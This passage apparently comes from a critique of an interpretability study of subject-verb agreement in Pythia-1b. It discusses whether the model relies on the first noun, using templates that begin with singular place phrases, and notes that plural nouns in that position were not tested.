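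The subject is always the first noun in Yao and colleagues' main template, which is also the best-known weakness of older templates. They also tested versions that begin with a place, such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". All six places are singular, so a model that agreed with the first noun would always choose the singular, and its margin would average about zero over a balanced set. The margin was 4.33, larger than without the added phrase, and the circuit remained as effective. This is good evidence that Pythia-1b doesn't follow the first noun when a singular place comes before a plural subject, but they didn't test a plural noun in that position.
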